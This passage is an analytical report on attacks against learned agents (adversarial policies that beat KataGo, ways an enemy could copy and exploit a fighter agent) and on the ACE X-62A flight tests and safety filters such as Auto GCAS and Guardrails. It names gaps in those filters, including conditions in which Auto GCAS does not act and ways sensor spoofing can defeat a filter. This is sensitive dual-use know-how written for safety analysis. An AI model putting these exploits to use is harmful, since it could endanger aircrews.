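| Same version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from trap positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring trap | 65,536 | 56% |
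| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Different type of network | Adapted ring trap | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. Training this adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. More search weakened some attacks. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the ring trap's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 search visits.

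In each of the defence's nine rounds, the team trained KataGo until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version reliably beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but the ninth adversary still won 42% of games. Another adversary, trained without playing any of the intermediate versions and with less than 5% of the defender's training computation, won 81% at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence did make attacks harder.

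KataGo's developer suspected that it misjudged large rings because its network is convolutional, which means it combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that the program reaches the level of top humans when its search uses 32,768 visits. It still lost 78% of games with twice as many visits, which makes self-play training a more likely cause.

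A later design that combines convolutional and transformer layers does better against the original attack (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*). In 720 games that began with a ring already on the board, the original adversary beat this network 23.91% of the time and a purely convolutional one 70.44% of the time. However, both networks learned from human games, and the team did not train a new adversary against either. KataGo's developers had already fixed their program so that the original adversary won none of 50 games, but new adversaries soon beat the fixed version.

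Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. But finding those attacks is difficult, and in their nine-round experiment it took 18 times as much computation as the defence.

### How an enemy could study an air combat agent

The Go adversary consulted KataGo's network every time it searched ahead, but an enemy air force would not normally have the agent's policy. It would also get far less practice against the agent in combat. According to AIhub, one of the humanoid adversaries trained for 20 million steps. At ten decisions a second, that would be about 556 hours of dogfighting, or 6,700 five-minute fights. To get that much practice, an enemy would need a copy of the agent to train against in simulation.

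An enemy could get a copy of the agent by capturing an aircraft or stealing software from a developer. Either could give it at least the access that Wang and colleagues had, and possibly the weights. The enemy would still need a reasonable simulation of both aircraft, but it could then run as many simulated fights as its computers allowed.

An enemy without access to the agent's software could record encounters with it, train a network to imitate its responses and develop tactics against the imitation. Research on simpler tasks suggests that this is plausible. *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Casper, 2021) used imitation learning to build adversaries that need few or no queries to their target. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen) also adds imitation to adversarial training, because lessons from past games may not carry over to new ones. An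 imitation of a fighter agent would probably be least accurate in rare situations, where exploits are most likely to be found.

An attack can also work without access to the target program. The adversary trained on KataGo beat two other superhuman programs without any training against them, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games, learned the trap and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. If a similar trap exists in air combat, an enemy could find it by computer and teach it to pilots, as long as it doesn't depend on superhuman timing.

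Physics would rule out many attacks, because an aircraft can only turn, climb and accelerate within its limits, whereas a Go player can place a stone almost anywhere on the board. But the humanoid adversary also had to obey simulated physics, and it still learned to win from the ground. *Adversarial Policies* reports that agents are easier to attack when they observe more variables. The X-62A agents received fewer than 100 numbers, which may have limited an opponent's options, although an enemy that can deceive the sensors would have additional ones.

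Fighter agents such as PHANG-MAN are also at a disadvantage because they do not search ahead, as KataGo can. When KataGo played without search, it lost every game to the opponent trained against it.

An air force could replace its policy regularly so that a stolen copy goes out of date, but it is unclear how different the new policy would have to be. In Go, an attack on the latest KataGo also worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through its training, but not against a much earlier one. The risk of failure would also deter some attacks. A trap that works 42% of the time exposes a serious flaw in a Go program, but few pilots would risk their lives on it. An enemy with cheap uncrewed aircraft might still try it.

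### Tests against air combat agents

No public study appears to have frozen a finished air combat agent, trained an opponent specifically to beat it and reported the opponent's win rate. *Improving Maneuver Strategy in Air Combat* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) comes closest. It trained two simulated sides in turn, freezing one while the other learned. The learning side could win more than 50% of fights and lose fewer than 15%, which is a score of at least 67.5% if a draw counts as half a win. Assuming even starting positions, where equal sides would each score 50%, the frozen side's exploitability was at least 17.5 percentage points. These results come from training, however, and the study did not repeat the attack on its final agent. It chose that agent through a league, where it won more than 44% of its fights and avoided defeat in about 75%.

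Other studies show that self-play improves agents, but not whether the improved agents can withstand opponents trained to beat them. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques* (2023), one self-play agent beat an agent trained without self-play by 726 wins to 99 in 1,000 simulated fights. The losing agent had never trained against the winner, so the result reveals little about the winner's weaknesses. *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022) trained three generations of a combat policy, each against its predecessors. The third beat the earlier ones, which shows that they were exploitable. A fourth generation trained only to beat the third would have shown whether the third was exploitable too.

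Small drones could make such tests possible outside simulation. *AgilePE* flew a learned pursuer and a learned evader against each other on real quadrotors without further training.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Developers can also use an adversary to prepare an agent for errors in its simulator. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, the adversary is a second policy that disturbs the environment to make the agent's task harder. The agent μ and the adversary η have opposite goals:

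$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k R_k\Big]$$

The reward $R_k$ measures how well the agent does at step k. Training alternates between the two policies, with one fixed while the other learns.

Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, used this method for a simulated 4.9 kg aircraft that had to follow a looping path in wind. At each step, their adversary changed the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and turning moments on the aircraft. The limits on the size and speed of these changes came from flight data. The comparison policies trained with random changes within the same limits, similar to the random variation van Hamersveld and colleagues used for their drone.

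The team trained four policies for each method and training length, and tested each policy in 1,000 simulated flights.

| Training method | Training rounds | Average error from path | Average of each flight's largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Random changes | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Adversary | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Adversary | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

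After 500 rounds, adversarial training reduced the average error by about 12% and the largest errors by about 24% compared with the best random training. Policies trained this way rarely strayed more than 15 metres from the path, whereas the others sometimes strayed 25. Developers would want the largest errors to fall most, since one large error can cause a crash. But after only 100 rounds, adversarial training gave the worst results of all, probably because the agent had not yet learned to cope with an opponent that was also learning.

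The test disturbances in this comparison came from an adversary trained against a separate, conventional controller. This made the comparison fair but did not reveal the worst disturbance for each learned policy. Marquis and colleagues have not yet flown the controller on a real aircraft. They cite a 2024 study that applied the same kind of training to planning flight paths in air combat, where the agent must also cope with an opponent's manoeuvres.

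## The X-62A dogfights against crewed F-16s

In December 2022, learned agents in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme took control of a real fighter, the X-62A, in flight for the first time. In September 2023, they flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. One of the developers, Shield AI, had bought Heron Systems, which developed the AlphaDogfight winner Falco, in 2021, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. DARPA had planned to fly the agents on small-scale aircraft first but skipped that step. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the programme manager, said in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that this saved a year or more.

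### A test aircraft with an off switch

The X-62A, also called VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft), is a two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft. It first flew in 1992 and is the only one of its kind, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*. Students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California fly it to feel how good designs and dangerous ones behave.

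The Air Force Research Laboratory spent $15 million on an upgrade that let the X-62A carry agents. A new computer system runs the agent, and other new software makes the aircraft respond like a chosen simulated model, which was an ordinary F-16 in the December 2022 flights. Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the X-62A, said the agents send commands as if they were still flying the simulated aircraft. The sim-to-real gap may therefore be smaller on the X-62A than on an operational fighter, which has no software to bring its handling closer to the model an agent trained on.

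Engineers can fly an agent that they do not yet trust because two layers of protection work independently of it. The first is an automatic safety trip system, which disengages the experimental software when the aircraft crosses any of the flight limits that make up its "safety sandbox". The second is a safety pilot, who can switch the agent off at any time. Matthew Niemiec, who led the laboratory's experiments with autonomous aircraft, said the safety pilot would let the team test autonomy ten times as fast. In September 2024 the aircraft flew with a further system, described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), that blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup controller.

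### From simulated opponents to a crewed F-16

Between 1 and 16 December 2022, the X-62A made 12 flights with agents, shared between ACE and an Air Force programme on long-range combat. ACE's agents came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL. The aircraft flew real manoeuvres against simulated opponents, using simulated weapons. This let the team check how an agent controlled the aircraft before it flew near anyone else. Engineers could switch from one programme's software to the other's in minutes, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*.

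Johns Hopkins APL also wrote the program that connected every developer's agent to the aircraft. According to APL, the program supplied the simulated weapons, applied the training rules and safety protocols, and kept the pilots and the ground team informed. This shared connection let the team fly agents with different designs under the same rules.

According to Warrior Maven, a second test window followed in April 2023. A third came in September, when the opponent became a real F-16. The team progressed in three steps.

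1. In defensive engagements, the agent manoeuvred to escape an attack.
2. In offensive engagements, the agent attacked the crewed aircraft.
3. In "high-aspect" engagements, the two aircraft approached nose to nose.

This order probably also increased the risk gradually. A human attacker can control the distance to a defending agent, but when the agent attacks, the pilot in front depends on it to keep a safe distance. In a nose-to-nose pass, both aircraft close at full speed, and either can cause a collision.

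The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Some news reports took this as the speed of a single aircraft, but it is more likely their closing speed. In a similar flight in May 2024, the X-62A reached a little over 550 miles per hour, and two aircraft meeting head-on at that speed close at about 1,100. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second, aircraft 2,000 feet apart are 1.1 seconds from impact, which leaves a safety pilot very little time to notice and correct a mistake.

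### Differences between the simulator and the aircraft

Hefron reported no major problems in the December 2022 flights, only "some differences compared to simulation-based results". In April 2024, after the dogfights, Hefron told reporters that gaps between simulated and real tests remained, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Neither statement included the size of the gaps.

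The most detailed public account comes from one of the developers. In Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, Chris Graham, a lead machine learning engineer, writes that simulation and flight "do not match one-to-one". In early test flights, pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, which made live engagements difficult. They suggested a rule of thumb for reducing the agent's closing speed as it nears the target. The engineers built this limit into training, and Graham reports that precision and safety improved in the next tests.

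Falco had relied on fast, close gun passes. Shield AI does not say whether its agent inherited this habit, and any agent could learn it in a simulator that does not penalize near-collisions. The pilots noticed the problem by flying with the agent, and the engineers could then express it as a simple constraint. A fault that appears only in rare situations would be harder to find this way.

In early simulations the agents consistently beat human pilots, Hefron said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, but those simulations also had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. The developers added such a rule before live flights began. The early wins therefore came partly from the agents' freedom to pull too hard without damaging the aircraft, which pilots of real aircraft don't have.

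Before an agent could fly, Shield AI also required it to score a kill in more than 90% of fights from an offensive start and to die in fewer than 10% from a defensive start. Engineers checked how smoothly it moved the controls, how efficiently it used hard turns and how accurately it aimed. The company says its agents trained against a league of opponents, as Falco did.

### Retraining between flights

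The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Shield AI said in an interview for The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024) that in one four-week period the team changed more than 30,000 lines and adjusted up to 8 million neural network parameters in each agent. Developers retrained agents daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight, according to The Washington Times (2024). Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, told reporters that the team had uploaded changes while the aircraft waited at the runway and switched between versions of an agent in the air.

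This is very fast for aviation, where a new control system normally takes years to reach an aircraft, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The speed also helped newcomers. Search reports that a team from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a new type of network for live flight within six months, although other ACE teams could need years. Rapid change helps development because engineers can correct a fault while pilots still remember it, but it also means that the 21 flights tested a changing series of agents rather than one finished agent.

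### What officials said about safety

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, and Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they had not taken control during the earlier flights either. These official claims cover only human intervention and include no figure for how often the automatic system disengaged an agent.

Valpiani said there were "no violations of the training rules", according to The Debrief's *DARPA’s Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight*. According to the Pentagon's programme update, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, the team trained and tested its agents on requirements covering the aircraft's limits, collisions with the ground and other aircraft, combat training rules, the zones where an agent could use weapons,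 and a clear line of fire.

According to Shield AI, two of the limits that would stop an engagement were flying below 10,000 feet and flying within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The altitude limit is ten times the minimum in the AlphaDogfight simulator, and the separation is twice what the Air Force requires of human pilots in ordinary mock combat. If the training rules also included the Air Force's ban on close head-on gun attacks, the agents could not use Falco's best tactic.

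The flights show that agents can learn to follow such rules while fighting, at least over a small number of engagements with a cooperative opponent. They are weaker evidence of how reliably the agents follow the rules, because an agent that commits a violation in one of every 100 simulated fights could have a clean record in the air, as could one that does so in one of every 10,000. The Pentagon's update refers to "new methods" for training and testing compliance but does not give the number of violations in simulation, where the team could run millions of fights. Shield AI describes its aim as "near-zero safety violations" and also gives no count.

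### Undisclosed results and the 2024 flights

Hefron declined to say who won the September dogfights. Officials withheld the win-loss ratio, citing "national security", and said only that the agents "performed well", according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024).

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely" in DARPA's tests of crewed against uncrewed fighters. He did not say whether the tests were flown or simulated, and he added that the result depended on how DARPA had structured them. He may have been describing simulations, in which Hefron said agents consistently beat pilots, so his remark isn't good evidence about the live flights.

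On 2 May 2024, Kendall sat in the front seat for an hour while an agent flew against a crewed F-16. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) reports turns at five times the force of gravity. *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* (Hatch and Kozaitis) reports that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls, and describes the flight as a series of test points, each covering part of a dogfight.

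Copp also wrote that the two aircraft raced "within 1,000 feet of each other". Taken literally, this would break the separation limit that Shield AI describes, but the figure may be approximate, or the team may have changed the limit. The discrepancy matters because a claim of zero violations depends on exactly where the limit lies and who measures the separation.

Kendall said after landing that the flight was enough to trust the agent with the decision to launch weapons. One flight with simulated weapons and a cooperative opponent can't support that conclusion. The agent also didn't have to find its opponent with its own sensors. The X-62A is due to get a modern radar and other sensors, which would allow a more realistic test.

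In later flights on the X-62A, Lockheed Martin tested agents it had trained to evade missiles. It flew them through more than 100 test points, which it said showed "robust sim-to-real transfer", according to The Aviationist (2026). Aerospace America reports about half a dozen live flights. Like the interceptor drone built by van Hamersveld and colleagues, the agents had trained in simulations with randomly varied flight dynamics. Lockheed's engineers had to correct their code during the tests, but they could load the new version within hours.

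### What 21 flights without a failure can prove

Suppose, generously, that all 21 flights were independent trials of one unchanging agent, and that none of them ended in a failure. If the agent fails on any one flight with probability p, the chance of n flights without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The 3/n rule for the 95% upper bound is an approximation. Setting this chance to 5% gives the exact value:

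$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 21 flights the bound is 13.3%, or more than one flight in eight. The record is too short to rule out a failure rate that high, but it does not show that the agents failed that often. An agent that fails on average once in twenty flights would still have about a 34% chance of completing all 21 without a failure.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
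|---|---|
| 21 | 13.3% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. ACE made its 21 flights in about ten months. At that pace, 3,000 flights would take roughly 120 years, and the Air Force has only one X-62A. Copp counted about two dozen more flights with AI dogfights between September 2023 and May 2024. Even if none of them failed, including them would lower the upper bound on the failure rate only to about 6%.

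The 21 ACE flights probably provide more evidence than 21 independent trials would, because each flight contains several engagements. Lockheed Martin's missile tests averaged about 17 test points per flight. At that rate, the ACE flights would have contained about 350 trials, and if these were independent, the bound would fall below 1%. But engagements on one flight share an aircraft, a crew, the weather and often a version of the software, so they probably provide much less evidence than 350 independent trials would. If a fault appears only in certain weather, for example, 17 test points on a clear day reveal no more about it than one does.

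It is also unclear how many of the 21 flights involved a crewed opponent. Kohler gives 21 as the total for the campaign, while Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 before the dogfights. On the official count, fewer than 21 flights had a crewed opponent, because the agents were still flying against simulated opponents in December 2022. The bound for the crewed dogfights alone is therefore higher than 13%.

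### Changing software

The calculation assumed that every flight tested the same agent, but several developers supplied agents and changed them almost daily. Let $p_1$ to $p_{21}$ be the failure rates of the versions on each flight, and $\bar{p}$ their average. The chance of a clean record is then

$$\prod_{i=1}^{21}(1-p_i) \le (1-\bar{p})^{21}$$

The 13% bound still holds, but only for the average over all versions that flew. An air force would put one version into service, probably the last. Flights by earlier versions count as evidence about that version only if the later changes did not make it worse. If the last version made three flights, those flights alone give an upper bound of 63%.

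Most changes presumably improved the agents, but retraining is less predictable than an ordinary repair because adjusting a network to handle one situation can change what it does in others. A later version of PHANG-MAN, for example, did better against one test opponent and worse against another. To claim a failure rate for a finished agent, developers have to stop changing it and count its failures from then on, or show that earlier results still apply.

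### An enemy who chooses the conditions

Even 3,000 flights with a frozen agent would establish its failure rate only for the mix of situations in the tests. Suppose an agent always flies into the ground when its opponent makes one particular low turn, and test pilots make that turn in one engagement in 2,000. The agent's failure rate in testing would be 0.05%, and it would have about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 engagements without a crash. An enemy who discovered the turn could make it in every engagement and cause a crash each time.

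KataGo's losses showed how large the gap between average and worst-case results can be. In the X-62A flights, the opposing pilots followed the test plan and the same safety rules as the agent. Search points out that the aircraft did not face non-cooperative adversaries. The test pilots had no reason to lure the agent towards the ground, and the rules would have prohibited it.

To solve this problem, testers would have to search for the conditions in which the agent fails, rather than fly more flights of the same kind. They would start in simulation, where a crash does no damage, and then check in flight whether the agent behaves as it did in the simulator. The X-62A suits the second step well because its safety systems let a team recreate some of the dangerous situations found in simulation at a safe altitude, with a pilot ready to take over.

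### The programme's reply

ACE's leaders say they did not set out to prove combat superiority. Hefron told reporters that the tests were meant to find a way to test learned agents safely in air combat, and that asking who won doesn't capture that purpose. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that seeing the X-62A only as a dogfighter "misses the point". He described dogfighting as a hard problem that let the team begin testing learned software in the air. Valpiani defined trust as achieving the aims of an engagement while complying with established norms, and the programme separately measured how far pilots trusted the agents.

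The reply answers much of the statistical criticism. A test programme can be safe even when the agent's failure rate is unknown, because a mishap requires both the agent and its protections to fail. If an agent failed on 13% of flights and the protections missed one failure in 1,000, a mishap would occur on about one flight in 7,700. These figures are illustrative and assume that the protections work equally well whatever the agent does. With 1.1 seconds to impact, the safety pilot would be much less able to prevent a mishap.

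ACE succeeded by its own standards. It flew learned agents close to another crewed aircraft, corrected them between flights and reported no safety violations. The agents' reliability remained uncertain, and Valpiani acknowledged that no civil or military route existed to certify learned software for flight-critical systems. The safety pilot made that uncertainty acceptable during the tests. An uncrewed combat aircraft has no pilot to press the switch, so its automatic protections would have to handle the failures a safety pilot would have caught.

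## A safety filter on the X-62A that overrides dangerous commands

In September 2024, the X-62A flew with Guardrails, software that gradually takes control from the pilot as the aircraft nears a safety limit. This is a form of run-time assurance, in which a separate, simpler system monitors a complex controller and overrides it when necessary. Guardrails kept the aircraft within its position and altitude limits even when the pilot tried to exceed them. However, the commands came from a human, not a learned agent, and the limits did not cover collisions with other aircraft.

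### How run-time assurance works

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that separates performance from safety. A primary controller, which may be a pilot or a neural network, proposes a command, and a monitor checks where it would take the aircraft. If the result is safe, the command passes through unchanged. Otherwise, a simpler, verified function replaces or corrects it.

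Engineers need to verify only the monitor and the correction. Their proof does not depend on how the primary controller works, so it still holds after developers retrain the agent. This would have helped in the X-62A dogfights, where developers changed the agents almost daily. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller. They also advise against a filter where a simple controller would be enough, because a filter adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for a cyberattack.

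### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on F-16s since 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

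Auto GCAS repeats a short calculation throughout the flight.

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled 5 g now.
2. It compares that path with a stored terrain map, plus a safety buffer.
3. If the path meets the buffered terrain, it starts the manoeuvre.
4. Once the aircraft will clear the ground, it returns control to the pilot.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli division said it had saved at least that many, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), which also reports that Israel will install the system on its F-16s. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is adopting it too.

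Preventing collisions was third in the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot warned that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. To find out how late the system should act, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that an automatic recovery would not bother an alert pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

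The record is strong evidence that a filter can rescue a competent pilot from a rare lapse. A learned agent might need rescuing more often, and the cause might persist. Popular Science describes two other saves in which the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to complete it. A faulty agent would not recover in this way, and if it dived because it misjudged the situation, it could dive again as soon as the system returned control. Some filters avoid this by keeping control until a person resets them, but in combat that could leave the aircraft unable to fight.

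Auto GCAS also has gaps that matter less with an alert pilot on board. It does not act when the aircraft is too slow, when its nose is too high relative to its direction of travel, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. Dogfights can produce the first two conditions, and an opponent who knew about these gaps could try to draw an agent into them.

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of F-16 pilot deaths from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. An early version of PHANG-MAN flew too low in five of 100 simulated fights. If all five would have been crashes and a filter prevented 98% of them, one fight in 1,000 would still end in a crash, which is ten times the "medium" rate in Air Force test guidance.

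### Control barrier functions

Auto GCAS switches abruptly from the pilot's command to a fixed manoeuvre. A control barrier function lets a filter intervene more gradually. Engineers choose a function h that turns the aircraft's state x into a single number, a measure of its safety margin. The aircraft is safe while

$$h(x) \ge 0$$

and h is zero at the limit. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

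$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where α is a positive constant. The margin can shrink quickly while it is large but must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. In the fastest decline the rule permits, a margin that starts at $h_0$ becomes $h_0e^{-\alpha t}$ after t seconds, which approaches zero but never reaches it.

Many commands may satisfy the rule. The filter picks the one closest to the command requested:

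$$u_{\text{actual}} = \arg\min_{u}\; \lVert u - u_{\text{requested}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

Here u is a command that the aircraft can carry out. A requested command that already satisfies the rule passes through unchanged.

For an altitude floor, h can be the aircraft's height above the floor, so dh/dt is its rate of climb. Suppose α is 0.1 per second and the controller can set the rate of climb directly. The aircraft may then sink at up to 100 feet per second when it is 1,000 feet above the floor, but at no more than 20 feet per second when it is 200 feet above. If an agent commands a descent of 60 feet per second, the filter allows it at 1,000 feet but reduces it to 20 at 200 feet. An aircraft that sinks as fast as the rule permits takes about 16 seconds to descend from 1,000 feet to 200.

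### When the controls act on acceleration

A real aircraft can't change its sink rate instantly. Pulling the stick back produces an upward acceleration, which reduces the sink rate over time. The command therefore does not appear in the expression for dh/dt, so the filter cannot satisfy the rule by changing the command. The rule may also permit a descent that the aircraft can't stop in time.

If the aircraft can accelerate upwards at A = 64 feet per second squared, roughly what a 3 g pull with level wings provides, it loses s²/(2A) feet of altitude while stopping a descent of s feet per second.

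| Height above floor | Fastest sink allowed with α = 0.1 | Fastest sink allowed with α = 0.5 | Fastest sink the aircraft can stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | 100 ft/s | 500 ft/s | 358 ft/s |
| 200 ft | 20 ft/s | 100 ft/s | 160 ft/s |

With α at 0.5, the rule permits a descent of 500 feet per second at 1,000 feet. Stopping that descent would take about 1,950 feet, so the aircraft would go through the floor.

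Hobbs and colleagues solve the same kind of problem for a vehicle approaching an obstacle by including the stopping distance in h. For an aircraft sinking at s feet per second from a height z above the floor, this gives

$$h = z - \frac{s^2}{2A}$$

The upward acceleration a now appears in dh/dt, and the rule becomes

$$a \ge A\left(1 - \frac{\alpha h}{s}\right)$$

With α at 0.1, an aircraft sinking at 100 feet per second from 1,000 feet needs an upward acceleration of only 5 feet per second squared. At 200 feet, it needs 56, nearly all of the 64 available. A full pull always satisfies this rule, so the filter always has a permitted command available, provided the aircraft can produce the full 64 at once. In practice, acceleration takes time to build up, so designers have to include that delay or add a margin.

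### How Guardrails blends commands

As flown, Guardrails did not search for the closest permitted command. Doing that with a realistic aircraft model requires heavy calculation, so the team used a simpler method based on the same theory. The software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn, its backup manoeuvre. The smallest safety margin along that predicted path is h, and the software uses it to mix the pilot's command with the backup command:

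$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

The constant β sets how sharply control shifts from the pilot to the backup turn. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the limit, λ is 1 and the backup turn completely replaces the pilot's command. For example, if the pilot commands 1 g and the backup command is 3 g, Guardrails commands 2 g when λ is 0.5.

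The mix depends on the aircraft's state, not on the pilot's command. Near a limit, it therefore weakens even commands that would steer the aircraft away from that limit. A closest-command filter would leave those commands unchanged.

### The September 2024 flights

*Guardrails* flew five times between 9 and 20 September 2024 and completed all 14 test points, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. It limited load factor (the g-force on the aircraft and pilot) and altitude, and enforced a geofence, a virtual wall around forbidden airspace. In each kind of test, the pilot tried to exceed the limits.

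| Limits | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard, asking for far more than 4 g | Commands stayed within the limits, but the measured load overshot by fractions of a g |
| Floor at 18,700 ft, ceiling at 22,700 ft | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed between them but bobbed up and down near the limits |
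| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned and flew parallel to the fence |
| Geofence and floor | Approached both at once with the nose about five degrees down | The aircraft banked away to about 60 degrees and pulled up |
| Geofence, altitude and load factor | Attacked the limits repeatedly, for ten minutes in one test | Position and altitude stayed within limits, with small load overshoots |

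In one particularly demanding combined test, Guardrails turned the aircraft away from the fence. The pilot then rolled from 75 degrees of bank on one side to 75 degrees on the other and turned hard back towards the fence with the nose dropping. The aircraft reached the altitude floor as Guardrails was turning it away again. The pilot then pulled hard, and Guardrails allowed the aircraft to climb but limited the command to 4 g.

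The team counts all 14 test points as successes, although the load factor exceeded its limits in some of them. Guardrails only capped the load factor command, on the assumption that the aircraft would follow it without overshooting, but the real aircraft did overshoot. A fraction of a g above 4 is harmless on an F-16, but the same error at the airframe's structural limit could cause damage. The team could set the cap slightly lower or use a more accurate model.

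Even 14 independent trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 19%. These tests are stronger evidence than this because the pilot was looking for failures. But a pilot can try only a few approaches in five flights, far fewer than a program trained to break the limits could try in simulation.

### A learned agent in place of the pilot

In theory, Guardrails protects the aircraft whether a pilot or an agent supplies the commands, but an agent may change its commands many times a second or hold the aircraft against a limit for longer than a pilot would. The closest evidence comes from simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related filter to a neural-network controller in a detailed model of the X-62A and had the filter steer the simulated aircraft away from another. The controller only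 had to hold a steady altitude, heading and speed, which is far less demanding than a dogfight.

Guardrails has not yet prevented a mid-air collision in flight, and its developers list that as future work. This is the main gap for dogfighting, because in the X-62A's dogfights a collision left the safety pilot less time to act than any other danger. The Air Force has tested a system called Auto ICAS that prevents both ground and mid-air collisions. AFRL described it as ready except for a secure data link that would let aircraft share their positions. An enemy won't share its position, so a filter in combat would have to rely on the aircraft's own sensors.

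### What a filter cannot do

A filter enforces only the limits that engineers write into it. Guardrails would let an agent waste its missiles, turn its tail to an opponent or attack a friendly aircraft, as long as it stayed inside the geofence and above the minimum altitude. Engineers could add a no-fire zone, but the filter can't tell from the aircraft's own motion whether a radar contact is hostile.

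The software's limits do not cover every danger to the aircraft. In some of the Guardrails tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly because the software did not limit pitch angle or angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Losing speed this way would make the aircraft an easier target in a dogfight.

False sensor data can defeat a correct filter. If the altimeter reads 300 feet too high, an aircraft that appears to be 200 feet above the floor is already 100 feet below it. Auto GCAS depends on satellite navigation and its stored terrain map, and an enemy can jam satellite signals. The system checks its inputs and stops protecting the aircraft when it detects a failure, so that it doesn't pull the aircraft into the ground. A pilot on board can still avoid the terrain, but an aircraft flown only by a learned agent would need another safe response.

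The guarantee also depends on the model of the aircraft. Guardrails treats the X-62A as a single point, ignores wind and assumes that the aircraft always points in the direction it is moving. Those simplifications were good enough for these tests, but combat damage could make the model badly wrong. In the altitude example, an aircraft sinking at 300 feet per second needs about 700 feet to level off. If damage halves the upward acceleration it can produce, it needs about 1,400 feet. Designers can allow for a range of errors by requiring the barrier rule to hold for every error in that range. This makes the filter more cautious and doesn't cover errors outside the range.

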